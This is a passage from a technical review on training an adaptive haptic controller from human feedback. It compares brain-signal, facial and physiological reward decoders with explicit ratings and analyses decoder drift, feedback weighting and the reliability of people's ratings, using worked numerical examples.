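Two studies from 2025 used the decoder's probability as a graded reward for a simulated robot arm that had to move an object to a goal without hitting obstacles. Nobody watched the arm, because the researchers replayed EEG recordings of twelve people from an earlier experiment by Ehrlich and Cheng. As Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe that experiment, people pressed a key for left, right or up, and a real robot turned its head, sometimes in the wrong direction.

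Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, added a brain-signal reward based on 1 − p to the task's own reward, which only registered success and collisions. For each person, they used a decoder trained on the other eleven people, and its accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%. By the end of training, agents with the task reward alone succeeded in 0% of attempts, compared with 39% for agents that also had the brain-signal reward and 54% for agents with a detailed hand-designed reward.

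Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, centred the reward on zero and gave it a weight, w:

total reward = task reward + w × (0.5 − p)

With 0.5 − p in place of 1 − p, a probability of 0.5 adds nothing to the reward. If w is 0.3, a probability of 0.9 subtracts 0.12 and a probability of 0.1 adds 0.12. In a bandit problem, both formulas rank the options the same way, because they always differ by 0.5. In a task with many steps, the extra 0.5 in 1 − p adds up, and an agent may be able to collect more reward by taking longer.

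| Weight w | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

The researchers suggest that a large weight amplifies decoding errors and makes the arm too cautious, which would explain why a weight of 0.5 led to the fewest successes and the fewest collisions. At a weight of 0.3, agents learned faster than with the task reward alone for nearly all of the twelve people's recordings, including some that were decoded with only moderate accuracy.

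The best weight, 0.3, probably won't carry over to other systems. In the study that used 1 − p, the best of the three weights tested was 0.7. The success rates in the table also have standard deviations of about 0.4.

A more serious problem is that Kim, Shin and Jang describe feeding the recorded segments through the decoder in sequence but don't explain how they matched each segment to what the arm had just done. If they matched wrong movements with responses to wrong head turns, the experiment is a fair simulation of someone watching the arm. Otherwise, the reward contained no information about the arm's behaviour, and the improvement must have another cause. Either way, these studies test a learning algorithm with realistic decoder outputs. Only a live experiment can show whether people's brains would respond clearly to each small movement of an arm.

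### Blood flow

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood oxygen. The sensor is a headband, and it tolerates movement better than EEG does. But the signal lags the event by 5 to 7 seconds. If the touch controller's user grabs an object every three seconds, the response to one grab arrives about two grabs later. The signal is therefore better for judging how the last half-minute went than for picking out a single bad vibration.

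The NEURO-LOOP project uses fNIRS to guide agents. In its first study, Santaniello and colleagues recorded 25 people who watched or controlled agents in three tasks, including a lunar lander game. Their decoders had an average F1 score of 0.67 when telling good behaviour from bad (chance was 0.50) and 0.46 with three levels of performance (chance was 0.33). The decoders did no better than chance in most tasks when tested on people whose data wasn't used in training. Adding some of the new person's data raised the two-class scores by 17%, but only to between 0.52 and 0.57.

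In a follow-up published in July 2026, Santaniello and colleagues used recordings from 21 of these people to train a simulated robot arm. They tried three ways of using the decoder's output:

- Adding it to the reward made little or no difference.
- Using it to decide which past experiences the agent should study more often helped a little.
- Using it to adjust the value estimates, Q, helped most. The decoder assigned each action to a class, such as "optimal", and the method raised or lowered Q by the typical value of that class, scaled by the decoder's confidence.

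The benefit of adjusting Q shrank when the researchers corrupted the decoder's output, so it did come from the brain signal. The benefit was greatest when the agent received the signals at the start of training. Some remained when they came once the agent had reached a 20% success rate, but none when they came later. The poor result for rewards suggests that a noisy extra signal may add little when designers already have a good task reward. This matters less for the touch controller, which has no other reward.

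### Faces, skin and heart

A camera can record facial reactions without touching the user. To test whether these reactions can train an agent, Cui and colleagues had 17 people watch a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's score, which gave them a reason to care about it. The researchers told them that a camera was recording their reactions, but not that a machine would learn from the recordings.

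A neural network then learned to predict the points from head movements and facial muscles. Training required no explicit ratings because the game supplied the correct answers. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi started with no information about which objects were good and inferred it from the people's faces. It did better than random driving in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring an interpretation that led to the best behaviour. The network could also rank clips of a robot sorting rubbish, a task it hadn't been trained on, when the researchers combined all the viewers' reactions.

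The live test was small, and random driving is a weak baseline. Faces are also hard for people to read. Six of the researchers tried to rank the three objects by watching the participants' reactions, and only one did significantly better than chance. A smile can mean satisfaction, amusement or frustration, and people may react late or in anticipation. The system also can't distinguish a frown at the taxi from a frown at a phone message.

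Facial reactions are therefore most useful for events that people care about and happen one at a time. A slightly better vibration might not change the user's expression, and a headset would hide their eyebrows, which were among the most useful cues in the taxi study.

Skin conductance and heart rate are easy to measure with a wristband. Skin conductance rises with arousal, so it can show that a vibration affected the user, but not whether they liked it. Heart rate has the same problem and also rises with physical effort, such as repeatedly reaching for virtual objects. Santaniello and colleagues propose adding skin conductance to brain recordings, so it would not be the only signal.

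### Movement, drift and recalibration

People can give ratings carelessly, but a loose electrode doesn't affect a rating as it does an EEG recording. *Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Cecotti, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reviews why the same mental event can produce different EEG recordings. Blinks, eye movements and jaw clenching create large voltages, often at the same frequencies as the response the decoder is meant to detect, so a band-pass filter can't remove them completely. People also differ in skull thickness and in the folding of the brain's surface, which changes how a signal reaches the electrodes.

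Recordings from the same person change too. The gel under the electrodes dries, the user sweats or gets tired, and the cap sits in a slightly different place the next day. In the 2017 robot experiment, one participant moved so much during a break that the cap slid backwards, and the researchers had to exclude that person's data. A product would have to detect a shift like this itself, or the agent would keep learning from meaningless rewards.

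A small change can make a decoder much worse. Suppose its scores average −1 for correct trials and +1 for errors, with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 0. It misclassifies about 16% of each. If drift adds 0.8 to every score, the decoder misses only 4% of errors but mistakes 42% of correct trials for errors. Good settings now receive far more zeros, although the user's opinion of them hasn't changed.

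The usual remedy is to recalibrate the decoder with new labelled examples. When the robot's correct actions are known, the user can watch it make another series of deliberate mistakes. The touch controller's labels came from ratings, so recalibrating means asking the user to rate again.

Software can also correct drift without labels, for instance by subtracting the recent average from each score. This works well if the proportion of errors stays constant. But an agent should make fewer errors as it learns, so the average score should fall even without drift. A correction that cancels this fall makes good settings look worse than they are.

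### Decoders for new users

The long calibration session would be unnecessary if a decoder trained on other people worked for everyone. In *ERP-XTTN*, Wyman and Hirshfield (2026) tested this under realistic conditions, using only three electrodes and always testing on a person the decoder hadn't learned from. Their filters used only past samples, because a live system can't wait for future ones.

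Their decoder finds up to four peaks in the average difference between error and correct trials, then checks whether the peaks in a new trial have a similar shape and size. Across nine datasets, its area under the curve averaged 0.025 lower than the best existing method's, but a designer can see which part of the recording led to each decision. When the decoder raised a false alarm, the recording usually looked like an error response, so some of these mistakes may be impossible to avoid with so few electrodes. Two of the datasets contained people's responses to a machine's errors. They covered 17 people in total, which is too few to establish how many users a ready-made decoder would not work for.

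Other recent work adapts the decoder to a new person without asking for labels. *SCORE* (Cui, Kan and colleagues, 2026) studies decoders that identify which of 200 images someone is looking at. These normally perform far worse on new users than on people who supplied labelled training data. The method uses responses it can match to an image with high confidence to rotate the new person's data so that it aligns with everyone else's. This improved the results for every person tested. *GALA* (2026) makes a similar correction during normal use, starting after the first five responses and updating after each new one, so the user needs no separate calibration session.

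These methods work because the software has information about what each of the 200 images looks like and can use the relations between them. The touch controller has equally good information about its four settings, but not about which of them should produce a response that means "good", because that depends on the user's taste, which the controller has to learn.

*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) describes a driving system that avoids the problem by using a model trained to predict a person's brain response from an image of the road. The prediction forms part of the driving agent's reward, so nobody has to wear an electrode cap while the agent learns. This makes sense for hazards that alarm almost every driver. It would do little for the touch controller, because a picture of a virtual object can't show whether a particular user likes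 to feel it vibrate.

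## The case for using both

A designer can use both channels in the same session. Decoded signals take no effort from the person but are more ambiguous than ratings, so supporters of combining the two want the agent to use each where it is strong. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) add in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* that one kind of feedback may correct the biases of another, and that an agent could ask each person for the kind that suits them.

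The touch controller could combine ratings and brain signals in four ways:

- ask for ratings at the start, train a decoder on them, and then use only the decoder
- use the decoder, but ask for a rating when its confidence is low
- collect both and weight each by its reliability
- play a setting partly to provoke a reaction, and learn from that reaction

### Calibrating first, then not asking

*Neuroadaptive haptics* collected ratings only to calibrate its decoder, before the experience that matters, so the questions didn't interrupt it. *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* puts the typical single-trial accuracy of calibrated decoders at 65% to 95%. At 65%, more than a third of yes-or-no rewards are wrong.

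Once the ratings stop, the controller in this design has nothing to check the decoder against, so the design suits short sessions better than a product someone wears every day.

### Asking when confidence is low

Suppose the decoder gives a 73% probability that the user noticed an error. A controller that requests a rating whenever confidence is below 80% would request one here, but not at 95%. The user answers fewer questions, and the answers replace the decoder's least reliable scores.

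But low confidence in a score isn't always a good reason to ask. If vibration is already far behind sound, one more rating won't change what the controller does. *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2020) therefore bases its rule on how much the agent has already learned about an action. In the paper, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The arm moved quickly through familiar situations. In unfamiliar ones, it slowed down to request a person's attention rather than a rating, so that the person could watch and an EEG decoder could judge the move.

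A neural network estimated the evidence that each action was good and the evidence that it was bad. With E as the total of the two, the agent's confidence was:

confidence = E / (E + 2)

With a threshold of 0.5, the agent keeps asking about an action until E reaches 2. A flaw in this formula is that conflicting evidence also raises confidence. If E is 10 and splits evenly, confidence is 0.83 and the agent stops asking, even though it estimates only a 50% chance that the action is good.

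In simulations with the same number of judgements, the behaviour the arm learned from feedback performed 55% worse without this rule when the judgements were 60% accurate, and 43% worse when they were 70% accurate. Wang and colleagues then tested the full system with six people. Feedback from four of them helped the arm learn. For the other two, the decoder was only about 51% accurate, and choosing better moments to ask can't fix that. The team didn't test people without the rule, so the evidence that selective asking helps comes only from simulation.

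### Falling back on behaviour

When a brain signal is unclear, an agent could also look at what the user does. *Toward Neuroadaptive Communication Interfaces* (Bruno and Santos, 2026) proposes this for software that helps people with language difficulties understand messages. The software would show each message in one of four formats: plain text, text split into segments, segments with pictograms, or segments with pictograms and keyword labels. It would choose the format mainly based on the user's behaviour, including correct answers, response times and requests for help.

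An EEG estimate of the user's mental state could influence the choice of format only if the recording passed checks on signal quality and calibration. When confidence in the estimate was low, the agent would use the policy based on behaviour instead. The format would change only between messages, and users and clinicians could override any choice.

This fallback requires no extra questions, because the software already logs the behaviour. It also suits the task, since a comprehension question has a right answer. Implicit signals are less useful for the touch controller, because a user who dislikes a vibration may pick up the next object as quickly as one who likes it.

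Bruno and Santos have not yet collected data. They plan a pilot with about 30 adults, followed by an EEG study with some of them. The EEG version would have to improve comprehension more than the version that adapts to behaviour alone. This is a stricter test than most brain-signal studies use, since beating a fixed display would only show that adapting helps.

### Weighting by reliability

When the controller has both a rating and a decoded score for the same grab, it can average them and give the more reliable one more weight. The standard method, *inverse-variance weighting*, makes each weight proportional to one over the variance of that signal's random error. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the error.

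Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2 and decoded scores have a standard deviation of 0.4. Their variances are 0.04 and 0.16, and the inverses of these are 25 and 6.25. Dividing each inverse by their sum, 31.25, gives weights of 0.8 for the rating and 0.2 for the decoded score. If the user rates a vibration 0.7 and the decoder scores it 0.4, the reward is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64. The combined standard deviation is √(1/31.25) = 0.18, only slightly lower than the 0.2 for the rating alone.

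The gain is much larger when the controller rarely asks for ratings. In this example, four decoded scores carry as much information as one rating, because the scores have twice the standard deviation and therefore four times the variance. Over 200 trials with a rating on every fourth, the 200 scores carry as much information as the 50 ratings. Combining them gives as much information as 100 ratings and saves the user over three minutes of moving the slider.

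All of this assumes that the two errors are independent. Averaging works because a rating that is too high often meets a score that is too low. If the glove slips, the user may give a low rating and also show an error response, so both errors point the same way. A decoder trained on ratings can share their errors too. With a correlation ρ between the errors, the variance of the combined reward is:

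variance = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. The last term is zero for independent errors and grows with ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Best weight for the decoded score | Standard deviation with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.179 | 0.2 | 0.179 |
| 0.25 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.194 |
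| 0.5 | 0.212 | 0 | 0.200 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the decoded score is useless on any trial that has a rating, and a controller that still gives it a weight of 0.2 does worse than one that ignores it.

Bias causes a different problem. Suppose, as before, that the decoder scores every vibrating setting 0.15 too high. With a weight of 0.2, this adds 0.03 to a single reward. But over the 200 trials above, the average score should get as much weight as the average rating, so the bias adds 0.075, which is most of the 0.1 by which this user prefers sound to vibration.

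Even so, it is better to base a weight on measured reliability than on trial and error, which is how Kim and colleagues chose 0.3 for their simulated robot arm.

### Feedback as a choice

Averaging requires both channels to report a number on the same scale. Many kinds of feedback don't, such as switching a device off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a common language for them. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice among options, some of which the person never sees listed. The designer has to specify the options and the behaviour of the agent that each option stands for. The person is then more likely to choose options with a higher reward:

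P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(each option))

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random.

Suppose the touch controller has a switch that turns vibration off. A user who presses it could have left it alone, so the press is a choice of no vibration over vibration. At first, the controller assigns equal probability to the user valuing no vibration 0.3 more than vibration and to the reverse. With β at 5, a user presses the switch 82% of the time if they prefer no vibration and 18% of the time if they prefer vibration. After one press, the controller therefore assigns an 82% probability to this user preferring no vibration.

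The agent combines several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. If the decoder also reports a bad reaction to the vibration, and the designer gives this weaker evidence a β of 2, the controller's confidence becomes 89%. Multiplying is correct only if the errors are independent once the reward is known. If a slipping glove caused both the press and the brain response, the controller counts one accident twice.

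The agent can use the same approach to decide which kind of feedback to ask for. It calculates how much each kind is likely to teach it, and can also consider how much of the person's time each takes. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative at the start and comparisons later. The researchers also suggest that the agent learn from which kind of feedback a person chooses to give. For example, someone who switches a robot off instead of correcting it probably thinks a correction wouldn't be enough.

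The formalism fits chosen behaviour, such as pressing a switch, better than it fits brain signals. People don't choose to have an error-related potential, and nothing makes that response stronger for settings they like less. Jeon and colleagues accept that some kinds of feedback won't fit. Even for behaviour, the designer can misidentify the options the user was choosing between. For example, a user who turned the sound off to answer the phone wasn't choosing between sound and silence as touch feedback.

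### Experiments with several feedback types

Metz and colleagues trained simulated robots and vehicles on six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. They learned a separate reward function from each kind and averaged their predictions, giving more weight to the less uncertain ones. The average did as well as the best single kind of feedback in one running task, but no better than a typical single kind in a walking task. They measured uncertainty by how much several versions of the same model disagreed, and these versions may all agree if the feedback is consistently biased.

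In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) learned a single reward function from preferences, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops together. They modelled each kind of feedback with its own probability formula, much as Jeon and colleagues suggest. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is near-optimal, this method scored 93.5 in a lunar lander game, higher than the 59.9 from averaging separate reward functions but lower than the 115.7 from demonstrations alone.

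Baur and colleagues also corrupted one kind of feedback at a time, without giving the algorithm any indication of it. In two simple grid worlds, agents that used all four kinds kept at least 90% of their score when the preferences, ratings or stops were corrupt. Agents that learned only from the corrupt kind kept between 22% and 79%. But when the demonstrations were corrupt, the agents that used all four kinds kept only 38% to 50%, about as little as when everything was corrupt. This suggests that combining feedback protects an agent from errors in most channels, but not in one that it relies on heavily. If the touch controller gives ratings a weight of 0.8, brain signals won't make up for bad ratings.

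Adding more kinds of feedback also increased the total amount. When Baur and colleagues held the total fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind in the control tasks, but in the grid worlds one informative kind often did better than a mixture. A program generated all the feedback in both studies, and neither included signals from the body. The studies support combining channels whose errors are separate, but a designer can't assume that the errors in ratings are separate from those of a decoder trained on them.

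### Provoking a reaction

An agent can also act to see how the person responds. *Cognitive and Affective Probing for Neuroergonomics* (Krol and Zander, 2019) defines a *cognitive probe* as something a computer does, or makes use of, to learn from the user's brain response to it. A computer might play occasional sounds to measure how busy someone is, or record which notifications increase the person's workload and hold those back when the person is busy.

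Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016), in *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, showed that a program can learn to steer a cursor from people's brain responses to its moves. Participants watched a cursor jump between the points of a grid, knowing which corner was the target. The researchers first trained a decoder for each person to distinguish brain responses to moves straight towards the target from responses to moves at least 135° off course. After each later move, the decoder classified the person's response, and the program made moves in that direction more or less likely accordingly.

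| Grid | Moves to target, random cursor | Moves with brain signals | Moves with perfect feedback (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 × 6 | 90 | 23 | 14 |

The participants didn't know they were influencing the cursor. The task was easier than the touch controller's because everyone knew the target and each move was clearly better or worse. The decoder's labels came from the geometry of the grid, so nobody had to rate anything to train it.

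Every exploratory trial of the touch controller is already a probe. The controller could also repeat a setting after an unclear response, instead of asking the user to rate it. But if four decoded scores are as informative as one rating and each grab takes three seconds, the four probes take 12 seconds, while one rating takes four seconds. Probing saves time only if the user was going to pick up those objects anyway.

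Users can decline to rate something, but they may not be able to suppress a brain response to a probe they haven't noticed. Krol and Zander therefore call for informed consent and for users to own their data. They also warn that a system that probes emotions could push users towards extreme ones. When asked openly for feedback, users at least know what information the controller is collecting.

### Who sets the threshold

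Wang and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one that worked best, which was 0.4 when judgements were 60% accurate and 0.5 when they were 70% accurate. A designer can do this in simulation but not for a new user, whose decoder accuracy is uncertain and whose taste is unknown. Bruno and Santos let users override the format but don't specify the confidence level at which behaviour takes over.

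In principle, the controller should ask the user when the expected loss from a wrong score is greater than the loss from asking. If a wrong score lowers the reward by 0.1 and a question lowers it by 0.02, the controller should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 20%. For a user who finds questions twice as annoying, that threshold rises to 40%. The designer can estimate the chance of a mistake, but only the user knows how annoying a question is, so a simple "ask me less often" setting would probably work better than a fixed threshold.

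### Whether rare questions can reveal drift

A controller that asks only when confidence is low can miss drift in the decoder. In the earlier drift example, the decoder's scores average −1 for correct trials and +1 for errors, with a standard deviation of 1. If the controller asks whenever a score is within 0.5 of zero, it asks on 24% of trials. If drift then adds 2 to every score, the controller still asks on 24% of correct trials, but it confidently treats another 69% as errors without asking.

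The remedy is to ask about some trials at random, whatever the decoder's confidence. *Online Semi-Supervised Concept Drift Detection with Density Estimation* (2019) uses random selection because it spreads the labels evenly over the data. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) describes methods that compare new labels with a model's predictions and request more labels when they suspect drift.

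A few ratings can be enough to detect a large change. In the earlier example, drift of 0.8 raised the decoder's error rate on correct trials from 16% to 42%. Suppose the user likes nearly every setting and rates 20 random trials out of 200, and the controller recalibrates if the decoder disagrees with at least seven of the ratings. The controller would detect this drift about 80% of the time and recalibrate needlessly about 3% of the time. The ratings would take 80 seconds. With 10 ratings and a threshold of at least four disagreements, it would detect the drift 67% of the time and recalibrate needlessly 6% of the time. If the drift began halfway through the session, only about 10 of the 20 ratings would come after it.

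These figures assume that the ratings are correct. If a user gets used to a vibration and rates it higher while their brain response stays the same, the ratings and the decoder will also start to disagree, and the controller can't determine which of them has changed.

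## How consistent people's ratings are

Checking a decoder against occasional ratings only works if the ratings are stable. For the touch controller, it is better to test whether one person rates the same experience the same way twice than whether different people agree, because two users can disagree about a vibration and both be right. Teams that collect human labels often judge quality by agreement between people, as Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement*.

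### Rating the same thing twice

In *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize* (2017), participants rated film trailers several times, and their answers fluctuated around a central value. The fluctuation was large enough that one of three recommender systems could look either the most or the least accurate, depending on which round of ratings the researchers used.

Several studies had people repeat other kinds of judgement. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of antithesis in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels, and saw some examples twice without being told. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants chose between two chatbot replies to each of their own questions, then chose again three days later. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar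 two replies were, and later saw the same pairs in reverse order.

| Judgement | Repeats | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label for a phrase | 80 per annotator | 76% and 84% kept their label |
| Preferred reply, first called "much better" | 46 | 74% preferred the same reply |
| Preferred reply, first called "slightly better" | 29 | 59% preferred the same reply |
| Similarity on a five-point scale | Not comparable | All within one point |

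The similarity ratings were the most stable, but a one-point difference on a five-point scale is still a quarter of the range. With so few repeats, the difference in consistency between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. If it is real, it matters for the touch controller, which should spend most of a session choosing between settings that the user likes about equally.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings don't express an opinion. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train language models on people's judgements.) In a public dataset, they found 44 cases where someone had scored an identical chatbot reply more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They attributed 25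 cases to people having no real preference and 14 to people forming an opinion on the spot from whatever came to mind.

These 44 cases don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for their large differences. But users of the touch controller may well have no opinion about two similar settings, and a "no difference" button would let them say so.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters can score systematically higher or lower than others, and they conclude that this inconsistency is not ordinary noise. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

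A simpler explanation may be that random errors become biased near the end of a scale. Suppose a user thinks a setting deserves 0.95 but is equally likely to rate it 0.2 too high or too low. The slider stops at 1, so the ratings are 1.00 and 0.75, which average 0.875. A setting that deserves 0.70 still averages 0.70, so the gap between the two shrinks from 0.25 to 0.175, and collecting more ratings won't restore it. If most of the prompts were clearly harmful, careless raters would have scored them too low for the same reason.

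### Two buttons or eleven numbers

*From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, by Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), is the most direct comparison of rating formats. The researchers showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of a partly trained robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers judged each move "good" or "bad", and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips were identical to the first. The researchers didn't mention this, and three robotics experts who tried the task beforehand didn't notice.

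| Answer format | Agreement with own earlier answer | Agreement if people answered at random |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0–10, same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0–10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0–10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

The last column assumes that people use every answer equally often. Yu and colleagues conclude that the numbers were about as consistent as the buttons if small mismatches are acceptable. Their conclusion seems fair. A tolerance of two points can accept five of the eleven numbers, but random answers would still pass that test less often than they would match on two buttons.

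These percentages roughly indicate how noisy each kind of teacher was. A person choosing between two buttons would give the same answer twice 76% of the time if each answer had an independent 14% chance of being wrong. The numerical ratings roughly fit a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, or 0.15 on a slider from 0 to 1. With that much noise, a controller comparing sound at 0.8 with vibration at 0.7 would rank them correctly about 83% of the time after four ratings of each, and 93% after ten.

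Some of the disagreement came from a shift in standards rather than random noise. In the second half, 48 of the 90 workers became more generous by at least 5% of the range, and 26 became harsher by at least that much. Noise alone would push more than a quarter of the button users past that threshold. A stricter statistical test found a change in 15 of the 45 people who used buttons and 27 of the 45 who used numbers.

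Giving numbers took hardly any longer, with both groups spending just under half an hour on the study. The two groups' answers correlated about equally well with the quantities that TAMER and COACH try to learn from feedback.

### Where the handle starts

Sliders introduce another error, because the handle's starting position can influence the answer. *Clicks, Drags, and Whips* (Blumberg, 2025) describes ten experiments on this by Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav, with nearly 23,000 people. In the first experiment, half of the participants dragged a slider and half clicked buttons, all from the same starting point. When asked how bossy they were on a scale from 1 to 8, slider users averaged 3.77 and button users 4.02. When the slider started at the right-hand end, answers moved to the right.

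Brucks and Levav think people form their opinion while dragging a slider's handle, and so give extra consideration to the positions it passes first. People who already knew they wanted an extreme answer often quickly dragged the handle straight to the end.

The difference of 0.25 points is about 3.6% of the scale, or 0.036 on the touch controller's slider. A fixed starting point shouldn't often change the order of the settings. But if the handle stays where the user left it, each rating starts from the previous one, so a setting can get a higher rating just because it came after one the user rated highly.

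The effect also depends on how fine the scale is. *Where Should I Start?* describes four web experiments, the largest with 3,744 people. On 101-point scales, significantly more people answered 25, 50, 75 or 100 if the handle started there. The starting position had no consistent effect on 7- or 21-point scales. Brucks and Levav did find a small effect on an eight-point scale, but with far more participants.

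In *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys*, Maineri, Bison and Luijkx (2021) also found that the slider's starting position affected answers in two student surveys, which had 6,343 and 4,124 responses. Showing students the exact numeric value led them to give more rounded scores, so it may make a slider less precise.

### What came just before

People also carry over how they used a scale in the previous question. In *Effects of Visual Priming on Rating Scale Usage*, Schoonees, Groenen and colleagues (2022) asked a randomly chosen group to rate how full a pictured cylinder was before answering questions on a five-point scale. This group used the lowest category less often than other participants, and the third and fourth categories more often.

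With the touch controller, the previous item is another setting. Suppose each rating is four-fifths the user's opinion of the current setting and one-fifth their previous rating. A user whose opinion of sound is 0.8 would rate it 0.70 after a setting they rated 0.3. If their opinion of vibration is 0.7, they would rate it 0.72 after a setting they rated 0.8, so vibration would score higher even though they prefer sound. People can also react against the previous item, as the dog trainers did, and vibration would then get a lower rating because it followed a better setting.

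Random order would even out either error, but an adaptive controller can't keep the order random. Once it plays sound on most trials, almost every test of another setting comes right after a trial with sound.

### People who use the scale differently

Some people give high ratings to nearly everything. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (2023) measured how much this affects ratings of songs. It predicted each rating from the user's average for other songs and the song's average among other users. The prediction rose by 0.278 points for each extra point in the user's average, but by only 0.065 for each extra point in the song's average. The real difference may be smaller, because songs typically had fewer ratings than users had given, which makes the song averages noisier.

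Yu and colleagues found the same kind of variation on a single task. They compared each person's answers with those of everyone else in the same group. Although everyone had watched the same robot, people who used buttons differed significantly from 58% of the others in their group on average, and people who used numbers differed significantly from 84%.

How a user personally uses the rating scale doesn't change which setting they rank first, but it can change how long the controller takes to find it, because the size of the exploration bonus is fixed. For example, suppose the controller chooses between two settings using an upper-confidence-bound rule with c = 0.25, and the ratings have no noise. If a user rates the settings 0.9 and 0.5, the controller tries the worse one about twice in 100 trials. If a more cautious user with the same taste rates them 0.8 and 0.7, it tries the worse one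 about 12 times.

### Getting used to a sensation

Ratings can also change because the experience has changed for the user. Triscoli, Ackerley and Sailer (2014), in *Touch Satiety*, had a robot brush people's forearms for about 50 minutes. After each trial, participants rated how pleasant it was on a scale from −10 to 10. Twelve people felt each of three speeds 40 times, in mixed order. They liked the medium speed most, and only its rating fell significantly, by about 0.02 points per trial, or 0.8 points (4% of the scale) over 40 trials.

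The decline was much larger for people who felt only one speed. By the end, a group that had felt the medium speed 120 times rated it 5.66 points lower than the group with mixed speeds did, which is more than a quarter of the scale. Some of this gap may arise because the first group had nothing worse to compare it with. One participant who felt only the fast speed found it intolerable and stopped after 169 trials.

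An adaptive controller tries everything at first and then repeats the favourite, which moves its user from the mixed condition towards the repetitive one. This repetition may make the favourite less pleasant. The size of this effect for vibration is uncertain because the groups were small, and because the nerve fibres that the researchers think may tire from slow stroking are in hairy skin, whereas the touch controller's glove vibrates on the fingers.

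### How drift can change the winner

In the antithesis study, one annotator labelled 5.6% of the examples from recent papers "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in another batch on a different day. The examples appeared in random order, so this shift affected all groups of papers alike. The researchers could still compare the groups, but the absolute percentages were less reliable.

Drift works the same way with the four touch settings. Suppose a user's opinions stay constant, but their ratings of everything rise steadily by 0.2 over 200 trials. On average, ratings are 0.05 too high in the first half and 0.15 too high in the second. If the controller spreads 50 trials of each setting evenly over the session, each setting's average is 0.10 too high, so the settings are still ranked correctly.

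Now suppose it still plays each setting 50 times, but tests sound mostly early and vibration mostly late:

| Setting | Opinion | Average with even sampling | Trials in first half | Trials in second half | Average with uneven sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.65 | 0.75 | 40 | 10 | 0.72 |
| Vibration | 0.60 | 0.70 | 10 | 40 | **0.73** |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.60 | 25 | 25 | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.50 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |

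Vibration scores higher than sound because the controller tested it later, when the user was rating more generously. The 40 late ratings of vibration average 0.75, and the 40 early ratings of sound average 0.70.

This schedule is plausible for an adaptive controller. If the controller switches to vibration after a few ratings that are high by chance, upward drift keeps raising its estimate for vibration, while its estimate for sound stays at the old level. Only an exploratory trial of sound can correct that. If ratings drift downwards, the estimate for the setting in use keeps falling, and the other settings look better than they are until the controller tries them again.

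A high learning rate doesn't solve this, because the last few ratings may be half an hour old for one setting and a minute old for another.

### Splitting ratings into good and bad with STEADY

Yu and colleagues developed a filter called STEADY, short for "Stabilizing Teacher Assessment Dynamics", to make scalar ratings more useful. It assumes that each person has one range of numbers that means "good" and another that means "bad", and estimates both from that person's ratings:

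1. It splits the first 20 ratings at their average into a positive and a negative group.
2. It adds each new rating to whichever group leaves the two groups further apart. The distance between them is the average amount by which one group's ratings would have to move to match the other's.
3. If the new rating is within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, it usually swaps the lowest positive rating with the highest negative one.
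4. It gives the rating a weight, and multiplies this by +1 or −1 to get the reward.

For a rating on the far side of its own group's average from the other group, the weight is:

weight = 1 + (share of the group between the two averages) + (share of the group between its average and the rating)

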